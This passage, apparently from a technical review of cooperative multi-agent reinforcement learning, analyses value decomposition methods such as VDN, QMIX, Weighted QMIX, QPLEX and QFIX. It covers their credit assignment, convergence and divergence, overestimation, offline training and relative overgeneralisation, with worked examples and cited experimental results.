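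### Larger teams and later methods

All seven tasks had two players and small maps, so the results do not show how VDN performs in larger teams. Sunehag and colleagues expected independent and joint learners to do even worse with more players, but left testing this to future work. They also left non-linear ways of combining the utilities to future work, so the experiments did not compare VDN with QMIX or other later mixers.

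Researchers have since used versions of the same games to test newer methods. *CM3* (2018) describes a method that trains agents alone before training them together, and tests it on an extended form of Checkers. Each player earns 1 point for squares of its own colour and loses half a point for squares of the other colour, so the players' rewards no longer differ tenfold and each has to clear a path for the other. CM3 reached the best possible score of 24 about 10,000 episodes sooner than QMIX, but the comparison did not include VDN. Independent learners did worse than all the centrally trained methods, even though each received its own reward and did not have to work out its share of a team score. Clearing a path brings the player who does it no immediate reward, so independent learners rarely discover that it is worthwhile.

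In *Residual Q-Networks for Value Function Factorizing in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, De Silva and colleagues (2022) compared VDN with later methods on versions of Switch and Checkers, training each method three times on each game. Their own method, RQN, adds a learned correction to each agent's utilities before summing them. VDN solved Switch, but took longer than RQN and weighted QMIX, a variant of QMIX that gives some joint actions more weight in training. QMIX and the basic version of QTRAN failed to solve it. Every method solved Checkers, but RQN earned higher and steadier rewards than the others.

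QMIX's mixer can represent a plain sum as well as many other combinations, so its failure in Switch must come from how it learned, for instance its settings or its exploration, and not from a narrower choice of value functions. Three runs are too few to tell which part of the learning was at fault.

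## What does each agent's term learn, and does the learning converge?

The first experiments did not show what the utilities converge to in general, or whether they converge at all. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) studied both questions for a simplified version of VDN in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. They derived an exact formula for each agent's utility and found a tiny task on which the values grow without limit.

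### VDN as repeated least-squares fitting

The simplified version is a form of fitted Q-iteration, which replaces gradual training with a series of complete fits. The learner has a dataset of recorded steps and repeats the following round:

1. It computes a target for every joint action in every state, using the current $Q_{tot}$: $y(s, \mathbf{a}) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}')\big]$.
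2. It finds the utilities whose sum comes closest to these targets, measured by the average squared error over the dataset.
3. It puts the new utilities in place of the old ones.

A round corresponds roughly to the training between two target network refreshes, which were 200 episodes apart in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The simplification leaves out exploration and gradient descent's slow progress, so it describes which values the loss moves the utilities toward, but not how fast a network reaches them.

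### A formula for each utility

In the simplest case, every agent sees the full state $s$. If the agents in the dataset chose their actions independently, one round of fitting gives agent $i$ the utility

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[y(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s, \mathbf{a})\big] + w_i(s),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, over whatever its teammates did in the data. The second is a fraction of the overall average. The offsets $w_i(s)$ can be any numbers that add up to zero across the agents, so they cancel in $Q_{tot}$.

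Wang and colleagues prove this with a generalised matrix inverse, but a shorter argument leads to the same result. At the best fit, the errors on all the steps where agent $i$ took action $a_i$ must average to zero. Otherwise, raising or lowering that one utility would improve the fit. Write $m_j$ for the average of agent $j$'s utility over the data. Because the agents chose independently, the teammates' averages are the same whichever action agent $i$ took, so

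$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i] = Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} m_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[y] = \sum_j m_j.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $Q_i(a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i] - \mathbb{E}[y] + m_i$. The data determine the sum of the $m_j$ but not how it is split among the agents. An equal split, $m_i = \mathbb{E}[y]/n$, gives the $(n-1)/n$ in the formula, and the offsets $w_i$ account for every other split.

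### A worked example

Suppose two agents play a one-step game, so the targets are just the payoffs. Each agent chooses A or B at random with equal probability.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Average for agent 1's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Average for agent 2's action | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 (overall) |

With two agents, the formula subtracts 1, half the overall average. If the offsets are zero, agent 1's utilities are −0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and agent 2's are 0.5 and 1.5. The four sums are −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 and 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, which match the payoffs exactly.

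The gap of 3 between agent 1's two utilities means that the team gains 3 points when agent 1 switches from A to B, whatever agent 2 does. Likewise, agent 2's gap of 1 means that the team gains 1 point when agent 2 makes its own switch, whatever agent 1 does. The levels of the utilities have no such meaning, because training constrains only their sum. Adding 10 to both of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 10 from both of agent 2's would fit just as well, but anyone who read the utilities as each agent's worth to the team would then conclude that agent 2 does harm.

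Because the payoffs in this game are additive, the gaps between an agent's utilities do not depend on how the agents behaved in the data. If agent 2 had played B 90% of the time, agent 1's utilities would be −0.3 and 2.7, still 3 apart. When payoffs are not additive, the gap can depend on what the teammate did during training. Suppose a crate is worth 1 point and takes two robots to lift. If robot 2 tries to lift it in 20% of the recorded steps, robot 1's utility for lifting is 0.2 higher than its utility for waiting. If robot 2 tries in 90% of them, the gap is 0.9.

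### Counterfactual credit

Apart from the fraction $(n-1)/n$, the formula compares how the team does when agent $i$ takes a particular action with how it does when agent $i$ behaves as usual. Difference rewards, an older rule for dividing credit, use the same kind of counterfactual comparison. Each agent receives the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken a standard action instead. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which trains the agents' policies directly, explicitly computes a baseline for this comparison. VDN needs no separate step because fitting a sum already produces the comparison.

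*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* links credit to prediction, and the formula also makes that link precise. The average $\mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i]$ is the best least-squares prediction of the target from agent $i$'s action alone in that state.

VDN and difference rewards give agents different values when all joint actions are equally good. Suppose five robots are in a state where every joint action leads to 5 points. Difference rewards give each robot 5 − 5 = 0, because no robot's choice changes the total. VDN gives each robot 5 − (4/5) × 5 = 1, so the utilities add up to 5.

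For a method like COMA this would not matter, because adding a constant to the credit of every action does not change which actions it favours. But Q-learning also uses the total in the targets for earlier steps. If the five utilities added up to 0, the learner would treat a state worth 5 points as worthless, and the robots would have no reason to go there.

### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that the agents in the dataset acted independently, given what each one saw, and that each had some chance of taking every action. Agents that each explore at random, as VDN's do, meet both conditions at any one moment of training. A replay buffer can break the independence because it mixes episodes from different stages of training. If both agents favoured action A early on and B later, the buffer contains many steps where their actions match and few where they differ, so agent 1's action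 predicts agent 2's.

Wang and colleagues also assume that each agent's observation identifies the underlying state. Observations may be noisy and may differ between agents, but two different states never produce the same observation for the same agent. The formula then has the same form, except that the first term averages over the teammates' observations as well as their actions.

This second assumption fails in the partially observed tasks VDN was built for, such as the warehouse and Switch, where even an agent's full history may not reveal the state. Wang and colleagues consider it a fair approximation when each unit in a battle can see nearly all the others, or when teammates exchange messages. They adopted it because no algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy for every Dec-POMDP with an infinite horizon.

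The formula can fail under partial observation. Suppose two robots each see one warning light, and each light is on half the time. The lights match in 80% of cases, and the team earns 1 point whenever robot 1's light is on. The average reward is 0.8 when robot 2's light is on and 0.2 when it is off, so the formula would give a gap of 0.6 between robot 2's utilities in those two cases. The least-squares fit gives a gap of 0, because robot 1's light alone determines the reward. The utilities behave like the coefficients of a regression with correlated inputs, so each agent's utility depends on how much of the reward the other agents' observations already explain.

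This general case probably has no equally simple formula. Wang and colleagues prove that such a formula would also solve every least-squares problem whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, and no general formula of this kind is known for those problems. The same is true if the agents' actions are correlated.

Where the assumptions hold, the results of ordinary training closely match the theory. Wang and colleagues trained VDN on a one-step game with two agents and three actions each. No sum of per-agent terms can fit the game's payoffs exactly. The formula predicts totals of −6.22, −4.89 and −3.56 for different joint actions, and the trained network gave −6.23, −4.90 and −3.57. A larger network gave nearly the same values.

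### How the values can diverge

Ordinary Q-learning with a table converges because each round of updates is a contraction. Take two sets of estimates that differ by at most 10 anywhere. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after one round, then 8.1, and so on, until they agree. In symbols, if $\mathcal{T}$ stands for one round,

$$\|\mathcal{T}Q - \mathcal{T}Q'\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|Q - Q'\|_\infty,$$

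where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference over all states and joint actions.

VDN adds a step, because it has to replace the targets by the nearest sum, and this step can magnify differences. With two agents, two actions and uniform data, the formula gives

$$Q_{tot}(AA) = \tfrac{3}{4}\,y_{AA} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,y_{AB} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,y_{BA} - \tfrac{1}{4}\,y_{BB}.$$

The four weights add up to 1, but one is negative. If the first three targets each rise by 1 and the fourth does not change, $Q_{tot}(AA)$ rises by 1.25, more than any of the targets.

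Wang and colleagues constructed a task in which this happens in every round. It has two agents, two actions and two states, and both agents see the state. In state 1 the team earns nothing and can never leave. State 2 works as follows, where $V$ is the highest current total in state 2:

| Joint action in state 2 | Reward | Next state | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | State 2 | $1 + \gamma V$ |
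| AB or BA | 0 | State 2 | $\gamma V$ |
| BB | 0 | State 1 | 0 |

The best policy is to play AA forever. (The target for BB is only approximately 0 at first, but the estimated value of state 1 shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ in every round.) Putting the targets into the expression above gives

$$V_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{3}{4}(1 + \gamma V) + \tfrac{1}{4}\gamma V + \tfrac{1}{4}\gamma V = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{5}{4}\gamma V.$$

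If $\gamma$ is above 4/5, each round multiplies $V$ by more than 1, and the estimate grows without limit. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the true value of state 2 is 10. Starting from 0, the estimate rises to 0.75, 1.59 and 2.54 in the first three rounds, passes 10 in the ninth, and exceeds 2,000 by the fiftieth. Wang and colleagues prove that the values diverge from any starting point. This is a serious weakness because practitioners usually set $\gamma$ to 0.95 or 0.99.

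The overshoot comes from the joint action BB. Its low target makes B look bad, and therefore A look good, for each agent separately. AA then receives this advantage twice, once from each agent.

A discount factor below 4/5 prevents the divergence but not the error. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, the estimate converges to 12 instead of the true value of 4.

The agents in this example still act correctly, because AA keeps the highest total even as the values diverge. But if a larger task added an earlier choice between entering state 2, worth 10, and a safe alternative worth 15, the inflated estimate would eventually lead the team to enter state 2.

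Wang and colleagues also trained an actual VDN network on this task, and its values diverged as they did in the idealised setting. This happened even when the agents' actions in the data were correlated, unless the agents always took the same action. In that case only two joint actions occur, and the task becomes a single-agent problem.

### Why on-policy data helps

Uniform data weights BB as heavily as AA, although a competent team would almost never play BB. Wang and colleagues therefore also analysed a version that collects fresh data every round while each agent explores at random with a small probability $\epsilon$. This data is nearly on-policy, meaning it comes from almost the same behaviour that the learner is evaluating.

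The two-state task shows the effect. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent plays B, which is $\epsilon/2$ once both agents prefer A. The fitting formula then gives

$$V_{\text{new}} = (1 - q^2) + \gamma\,(1 + q^2)\,V.$$

Uniform data corresponds to $q = 1/2$, which gives the earlier factor of 5/4. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, $q$ is 0.05 and the factor $1 + q^2$ is 1.0025. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate then converges to about 10.2, close to the true 10. It would diverge only if each agent played B at least a third of the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on this task, the values were stable with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.01 and diverged when all actions were random.

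The general theorem covers any task that meets the observation assumption and has a single optimal policy. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, there is at least one fixed point, a set of values that a further round leaves unchanged, at which the agents' choices are optimal. The learner cannot leave a region around this point. If the agents already choose optimally and their values are roughly right, both remain true after the next round. When nearly all the data comes from the best joint action, the fit is nearly exact for that action, and errors on other joint actions have little weight.

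The theorem does not guarantee that a learner starting from random weights will reach this region, and it does not exclude other fixed points with worse policies. It also allows very little exploration. For five robots with eight actions each, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a best joint action that beats all others by 1, the bound in the proof permits roughly one random action in 26 billion. This is only a sufficient condition, and the experiments were stable with far more exploration. The theorem therefore helps explain why VDN is stable in practice, but does not guarantee that stability.

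Ordinary VDN training lies between the two extremes. Its replay buffer holds data from many earlier policies, but as exploration declines and new episodes replace old ones, the data becomes more like what the current policy would generate.

### Overestimation from adding maxima

Even when the values converge, Q-learning tends to overestimate them. Its target uses the highest of several noisy estimates, and the highest is often one whose error is positive. If eight actions are all worth 0 and each estimate is slightly off in a random direction, the largest of the eight will usually be above 0. VDN takes one such maximum for each agent and adds the maxima together.

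Ireland and Montana (2024), in *REValueD*, calculated the effect for a related problem, in which a single agent sees the whole state and chooses an action with several parts, such as one setting for each joint of a robot. They assumed that every estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between $-b$ and $b$. For $n$ parts with $k$ options each, their formulas give the following errors in the target:

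| How the learner represents the value | Average overestimate | With $n = 5$, $k = 8$ | Standard deviation with $n = 5$, $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate value for each combination | $\gamma b\,(k^n - 1)/(k^n + 1)$ | $1.00\,\gamma b$ | below $0.001\,\gamma b$ |
| Sum of utilities | $\gamma b\, n\,(k - 1)/(k + 1)$ | $3.89\,\gamma b$ | $0.44\,\gamma b$ |
| Mean of utilities | $\gamma b\,(k - 1)/(k + 1)$ | $0.78\,\gamma b$ | $0.09\,\gamma b$ |

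Adding the utilities increases both the overestimate and the noise compared with no decomposition. Averaging them reduces the overestimate but still adds noise.

The comparison depends heavily on assuming that the errors have the same size $b$ in every row. To represent the same total, averaged utilities must be $n$ times as large as summed ones. If their errors were also $n$ times as large, the last two rows would be identical. The errors in a trained VDN are also not independent, because training pushes their sum towards zero on the joint actions in the data.

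In practice, however, the mean generally did better than the sum when Ireland and Montana tested both on simulated bodies that have to walk, run or swim. They consider overestimation the likely cause of the sum's worse results. Both versions give the same best actions for the same utilities, so a designer can switch between them without affecting how agents choose.

Ireland and Montana reduced the noise by training several networks and averaging their utilities in the target. If the errors of the $K$ networks are independent, this divides the variance by $K$ but leaves the overestimate unchanged. Using several networks with the averaging method raised its score from 626 to 751 on the task of making a simulated dog with 38 action parts run.

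### Learning from a fixed dataset

The divergence result suggests that VDN should have most trouble in offline training, where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. Wang and colleagues tested this on nine maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in AI. On each map they trained a VDN team in the usual way and kept its entire experience, between 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. These teams eventually won between 61.7% and 99.6% of their battles. Wang and colleagues then trained new teams from the recordings alone.

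The new VDN teams performed poorly. QTRAN and QPLEX, two methods designed to cover every set of values that satisfies IGM, did best. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' proof that a learner that can represent all such values converges to the optimal ones from any data that includes every joint action, provided that observations reveal the state. Giving VDN as many parameters as QPLEX helped on some easy maps but did not fundamentally improve results on the harder ones.

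VDN can evidently represent winning policies on these maps, since the recordings came from VDN teams that won most of their battles. The difficulty must therefore lie in learning from fixed data. We cannot tell from the win rates whether diverging values caused it, since a learner that cannot test actions may also overrate those that are rare in the recordings. Wang and colleagues also appended the global state to every agent's observations to make the tasks match their theory, so these teams had more information than VDN normally uses.

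In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) trained agents on recordings of expert play in a simulated robot task. Value estimates and losses stayed bounded with VDN's sum, while they grew exponentially with a non-linear mixer like QMIX's.

The two findings are compatible because the data and the learners differ. The two-state example diverges on uniformly random data, whereas expert recordings resemble the near-optimal data for which Wang and colleagues proved that a good fixed point exists. Lee and colleagues also train a separate policy network, penalise it for deviating from the recorded behaviour, and compute their targets using that policy's actions instead of a maximum over all actions.

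Lee and colleagues attribute the mixer's growth to its slopes, the amounts by which $Q_{tot}$ changes when a utility changes. In their analysis, training magnifies errors when $\gamma$ times the overall size of these slopes exceeds 1. VDN's slopes are all 1, so for two agents their overall size is $\sqrt{2}$, and the product exceeds 1 for any $\gamma$ above 0.71. VDN nevertheless remained stable, so this condition cannot be the whole explanation.

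Their remedy is simple. For each batch of data, they subtract the mean of $Q_{tot}$ from both the estimate and the target and divide both by the average deviation from that mean, $\sigma$. The mean cancels in the TD error, so the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{tot} - y)^2\big].$$

The learner treats $\sigma$ as a constant, so the best fit to a given set of targets does not change, but large values no longer cause large updates. The non-linear mixer then trained stably and performed about as well as the recorded experts.

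VDN lost its advantage once the mixer was repaired. Lee and colleagues compared four ways of building the team's value on four continuous control tasks, in 16,384 runs. The mixer came first or second in 17 of 24 configurations, while VDN reached what they call a clear performance ceiling. Part of the mixer's lead may come from its access to the global state.

How the agents turned values into actions also had a large effect. Training policies to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones, was more reliable than training them to maximize value with a penalty for departing from the data. A small departure by one agent can produce a joint action that is absent from the data, and the value estimates for such actions are unreliable.

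This may also explain why VDN did better on SMAC than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues found that all four methods performed comparably on two of the smaller SMAC maps. The mixer outperformed the others only on SMACv2, a version of the benchmark with more randomness.

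## Which team values can a sum not represent, and when does that change behaviour?

One possible reason for VDN's performance ceiling is that a sum can't express how agents' actions depend on each other. In a sum, one agent's switch from action A to action B changes the team's value by the same amount whatever its teammates do. For two agents with two actions each, this means that

$$Q_{tot}(A,A) + Q_{tot}(B,B) = Q_{tot}(A,B) + Q_{tot}(B,A).$$

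A crate that takes two robots to lift breaks this rule. If A is waiting and B is lifting, the left side is 0 + 1 and the right side is 0 + 0. The restriction tightens as the team grows. For the five warehouse robots, a sum has 5 × 7 + 1 = 36 free numbers in each situation to approximate 32,768 joint values.

A poor approximation can still lead to the right choice. Rashid and colleagues give an example in which two agents earn 2 points for (A, A), 8 for (B, B) and 1 if their actions differ. If both agents act at random, the least-squares fit gives totals of 0, 6 and 3, in the same order. Every total is off by 2, but (B, B) still has the highest, so both agents choose B.

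### A wrong value that misleads an earlier choice

The same kind of error does harm when an earlier decision depends on it. In a two-step game that Rashid and colleagues designed, agent 1's first action determines which of two payoff tables the team faces in the second step. After A, every joint action pays 7. After B, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
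| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The team should take the second branch and then play (B, B) for 8 points. With uniformly random data, the best-fitting sum gives that branch's payoff table the values −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. The agents would play (B, B) if they reached the second branch, but they value it at only 6.5, so they take the other branch for a guaranteed 7 points.

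Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX for 5,000 episodes in which the agents always acted at random, so that exploration could not affect the comparison:

| Learned total | VDN | QMIX | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) in the second branch | −1.87 | 0.00 | 0 |
| (A, B) in the second branch | 2.31 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (B, A) in the second branch | 2.33 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (B, B) in the second branch | 6.51 | 8.00 | 8 |
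| First step, safe branch | 6.94 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| First step, second branch | 6.35 | 7.92 | 7.92 |

The true first-step values are 0.99 × 7 and 0.99 × 8, because a discount factor of 0.99 applies to the second step. VDN earned 7 and QMIX earned 8.

VDN's mistake depends on the random data as well as on the sum. Suppose each agent plays B with probability $p$ in the second branch. An agent that plays B then earns the team $1 + 7p$ on average, and the overall average is $2p + 6p^2$. The fitted value of (B, B) is therefore

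$$2(1 + 7p) - (2p + 6p^2) = 2 + 12p - 6p^2.$$

The fitted value is 6.5 at $p = 0.5$ and passes 7 at $p \approx 0.59$. Discounting does not change this threshold, because it scales both branches equally. B is the better action for each agent at every value of $p$, so agents that act on their utilities will mostly play it. If they explore with probability 0.1, $p$ is 0.95 and the fitted value is 7.99. A VDN team whose exploration declines during training should therefore learn to take the second branch once newer episodes outweigh the random ones in its replay buffer.

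Rashid and colleagues also measured how far the highest learned team value was from the true maximum in randomly generated one-step games. One joint action gave a reward of 10, and the others gave random rewards between 0 and 10. The researchers used two to four agents with two to four actions each, ran each setting ten times, and again had the agents act at random. QMIX's highest learned value was much closer to 10 than VDN's.

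Larger games are harder for VDN because each joint action's own payoff has less weight in its least-squares fitted value. With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, that weight is $(n(k-1)+1)/k^n$, and the rest falls on other payoffs, which average 5. The joint action worth 10 therefore has an average fitted value of 8.75 with two agents and two actions each, but only 5.25 with four agents and four actions each. Another joint action may then have the highest fitted value.

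### When the agents choose the wrong action

A sum can also lead agents to the wrong action in the current step. Son and colleagues showed this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

They trained VDN and QMIX on 20,000 steps of random play. Both teams learned to avoid the best joint action, (A, A):

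| Joint action | Payoff | Best-fitting sum | VDN's learned total | QMIX's learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| Only one plays A | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

VDN's utility for A is low because it averages over what the partner did in the data. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner plays A. Playing A earns $8q - 12(1-q)$ on average, and playing B or C earns $-12q$. A is better only if

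$$20q - 12 > -12q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{3}{8}.$$

A random partner plays A a third of the time, slightly too rarely for an agent to prefer A. By comparison, in the game that pays 2, 1, 1 and 8, an agent prefers B when its partner plays B more than an eighth of the time.

This mistake, unlike the one in the two-step game, reinforces itself. If both agents prefer B and explore with probability $\epsilon$, each plays A with probability $\epsilon/3$, which is at most a third. Reducing exploration makes A look even worse. If both agents already preferred A, they would play it with probability $1 - 2\epsilon/3$ and keep preferring it for any $\epsilon$ below about 0.94. VDN can therefore settle on either choice, depending on the early data.

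Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation: an agent's part of the best joint action looks worse than a poorer alternative because its partners usually fail to do their parts. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, derived the threshold for a simple hunting game. Two predators stand next to their prey, and each can move left, move right or try to catch it. The team gains $g$ if both try and loses $c$ if only one does, and either event ends the episode. If the values of later steps are near zero, a predator prefers moving away when

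$$g < c\left(\frac{1}{q} - 2\right),$$

where $q$ is the probability that its partner tries to catch the prey. If the partner acts at random, $q$ is 1/3 and the catch looks worse whenever the penalty exceeds the gain. If $q$ is 3/7, the penalty has to exceed three times the gain, and if $q$ is above 1/2, no penalty is large enough. Son and colleagues' payoffs, with $g = 8$ and $c = 12$, give the same 3/8 as before.

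### Penalties in larger games

In Gupta and colleagues' main experiment, eight predators hunted three prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Three predators had to act at once to catch a prey, which earned 1 point, while an attempt by one or two predators incurred a penalty. VDN solved the task with penalties of 0 and 0.004, but failed with 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. QMIX also failed at those three penalties.

These penalties are tiny compared with the reward, but a catch by chance is also rare. Suppose three predators surround a prey and two of them choose at random among six actions. The probability that both try to catch it is 1/36. If the third predator also tries, the team catches the prey with probability 1/36 and is penalised with probability 35/36. If the third does something else, the team is penalised whenever at least one of the others tries, which has probability 11/36. Trying is therefore worthwhile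 on average only if the penalty is below 1/24, or about 0.042. The observed threshold is lower still, probably in part because a failed attempt does not end the episode, so penalties can accumulate.

Son and colleagues' predator-prey task required two predators for a catch. With four predators and penalties of 1 or 1.5, both VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey.

Standard benchmarks can hide this weakness. SMAC's default reward does not penalise a team for losing its own units. Gupta and colleagues added such a penalty. VDN and QMIX still did well when an allied unit counted half as much as an enemy unit, but when the two counted equally, they failed on many maps, including a normally easy one.

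UneVEn keeps VDN's sum but changes the data it is trained on. It learns to predict rewarded events, such as catches and failed attempts, separately from how many points each is worth. It can then compute how the agents would act if failed attempts were penalised less, and it has them sometimes act that way while exploring. They catch more prey together, which raises $q$ and makes the catch attractive in the original task too. UneVEn solved the hunt at all four positive penalties. However, the designer has to know which events matter and how many points each is worth, or learn this separately.

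### QMIX: any increasing function

Other methods replace the sum. QMIX computes

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0,$$

where $f_s$ is QMIX's state-dependent mixer, whose weights are all non-negative. This is enough to represent the second branch of the two-step game exactly. If A has a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1 for both agents, $f_s$ only has to turn a sum of 0 into 0, a sum of 1 into 1 and a sum of 2 into 8.

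QMIX can't represent values for which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. For example, suppose the two robots that meet in an aisle earn 1 point if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. With random data, VDN values all four joint actions at 0.5, so the robots have no reason to prefer either side. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows that QMIX's best fit gives 1 to one of the two good joint actions and 1/3 to the other three. The robots then pass each other, even though three of the four values are wrong.

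*Weighted QMIX* also claims that QMIX's best fit to Son and colleagues' three-action game favours the wrong action. The fit it shows gives −12 to (A, A) and the exact payoff to every other joint action, for a total squared error of 20² = 400, but other fits have lower error. Giving −8 to all five joint actions that include A lowers the error to 320, and QMIX learned almost exactly these values in Son and colleagues' experiment. Giving 8 to (A, A) and −6 to everything else lowers it to 288. That fit is also monotonic, and it makes (A, A) the best choice. QMIX therefore fails on this game because training stopped at a poorer fit, not because the mixer can't represent a better one.

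In a harder version of the game, representation is the obstacle. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, changed the payoffs for (B, B) and (C, C) from 0 to 6. The best monotonic fit that favours (A, A) then has an error of 486, compared with 344 for one that favours (C, C). In their experiments, VDN and QMIX both settled on an inferior joint action when trained on uniform data.

### Weighting the best actions more heavily

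Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's mixer but changes which errors matter most:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[w\,(Q_{tot} - y)^2\big]$$

In one version, the weight $w$ is 1 for the best joint action and a smaller number $\alpha$ for all others. In the other, $w$ is 1 whenever $Q_{tot}$ is below the target and $\alpha$ otherwise. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for either version, some positive $\alpha$ recovers the best joint action when every agent sees the state and the fit is exact.

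Weighting can also help a plain sum. In the three-action game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, suppose the least-squares fit gives (A, A) a weight of 1 and every other joint action a weight of $\alpha$. The fitted sum is then largest at (A, A) for any $\alpha$ below 0.75. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the totals approach 8 when both agents play A, 0.8 when one does and −6.4 when neither does.

The difficulty is that the learner does not know the best joint action in advance. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second value function, $\hat{Q}$, with its own agent networks and an unrestricted mixer. The ordinary $Q_{tot}$ proposes the best next action, and $\hat{Q}$ supplies its value for the target:

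$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}\big(s', \mathbf{h}', \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}')\big)$$

The second weighting resembles hysteretic Q-learning and shares its weakness in random environments, where a lucky outcome also looks like an underestimate.

Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved a predator-prey task that QMIX failed, in which two of the eight agents had to act together and a lone attempt was penalised 2 points. But on a SMAC map called corridor, both versions did worse than QMIX until Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture of $\hat{Q}$. In Gupta and colleagues' harder predator-prey task, Weighted QMIX succeeded with a penalty of 0.004 but failed at the three higher penalties. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, because $\hat{Q}$ can't identify a good joint action that the agents almost never try.

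### Representing every value that satisfies IGM

QTRAN, Son and colleagues' method, keeps a sum for choosing actions and learns an unrestricted joint value $Q$ alongside it. Training pushes the networks towards the condition

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) - Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + V(\mathbf{h}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{for the agents' preferred joint action} \\ \ge 0 & \text{for all others,} \end{cases}$$

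where $V$ is a learned correction that does not depend on the actions. The sum then has to be accurate only for the preferred joint action and may be too high elsewhere. In the three-action game, QTRAN's sum was 8.00 for (A, A) and about 6.1 for (A, B), whose payoff is −12. The agents chose correctly. QTRAN enforces the condition only through penalties in its loss, however, and it performed poorly on SMAC. As Amato points out, its proofs show that it satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every function that does.

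QPLEX builds IGM into the mixer. It splits each utility into its maximum, $V_i$, and an advantage $A_i = Q_i - V_i$, which is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for any other. After rescaling both parts using the joint history, it computes

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i V_i(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0.$$

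The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole joint action, so the team value can drop by any positive amount when agents depart from the best joint action. Positive weights cannot change which action is best for an agent. Wang and colleagues prove that, with large enough networks, this form can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* achieves the same coverage with a simpler correction, called QFIX. In the version that extends VDN, the total is

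$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i(h_i, a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w > -1.$$

The first term is VDN's sum, and two small networks supply $w$ and $b$. If both are 0, the method is VDN.

The three-action game shows how the correction works. Give each agent a utility of 4 for A and 3 for B and C, so the advantages are 0, −1 and −1, and set $b$ to 0:

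| Joint action | VDN's sum | $w$ | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | any | 0 | 8 |
| Only one plays A | 7 | 19 | 19 × (−1) | −12 |
| Neither plays A | 6 | 3 | 3 × (−2) | 0 |

In practice, QFIX blocks gradients from flowing through the advantages in the correction term. Each agent's network therefore still receives VDN's update, but with a TD error computed from the corrected total. Blocking these gradients noticeably improves performance, although the reason is not fully understood.

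QFIX also needs fewer parameters than QPLEX. On SMACv2, the mixers for teams of Protoss units, one of StarCraft's three races, had these sizes:

| Method | Mixer parameters, 5 units | Mixer parameters, 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX | 38,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 882,000 |
| QFIX extending VDN | 20,000 | 138,000 |
| QFIX extending QMIX | 54,000 | 743,000 |

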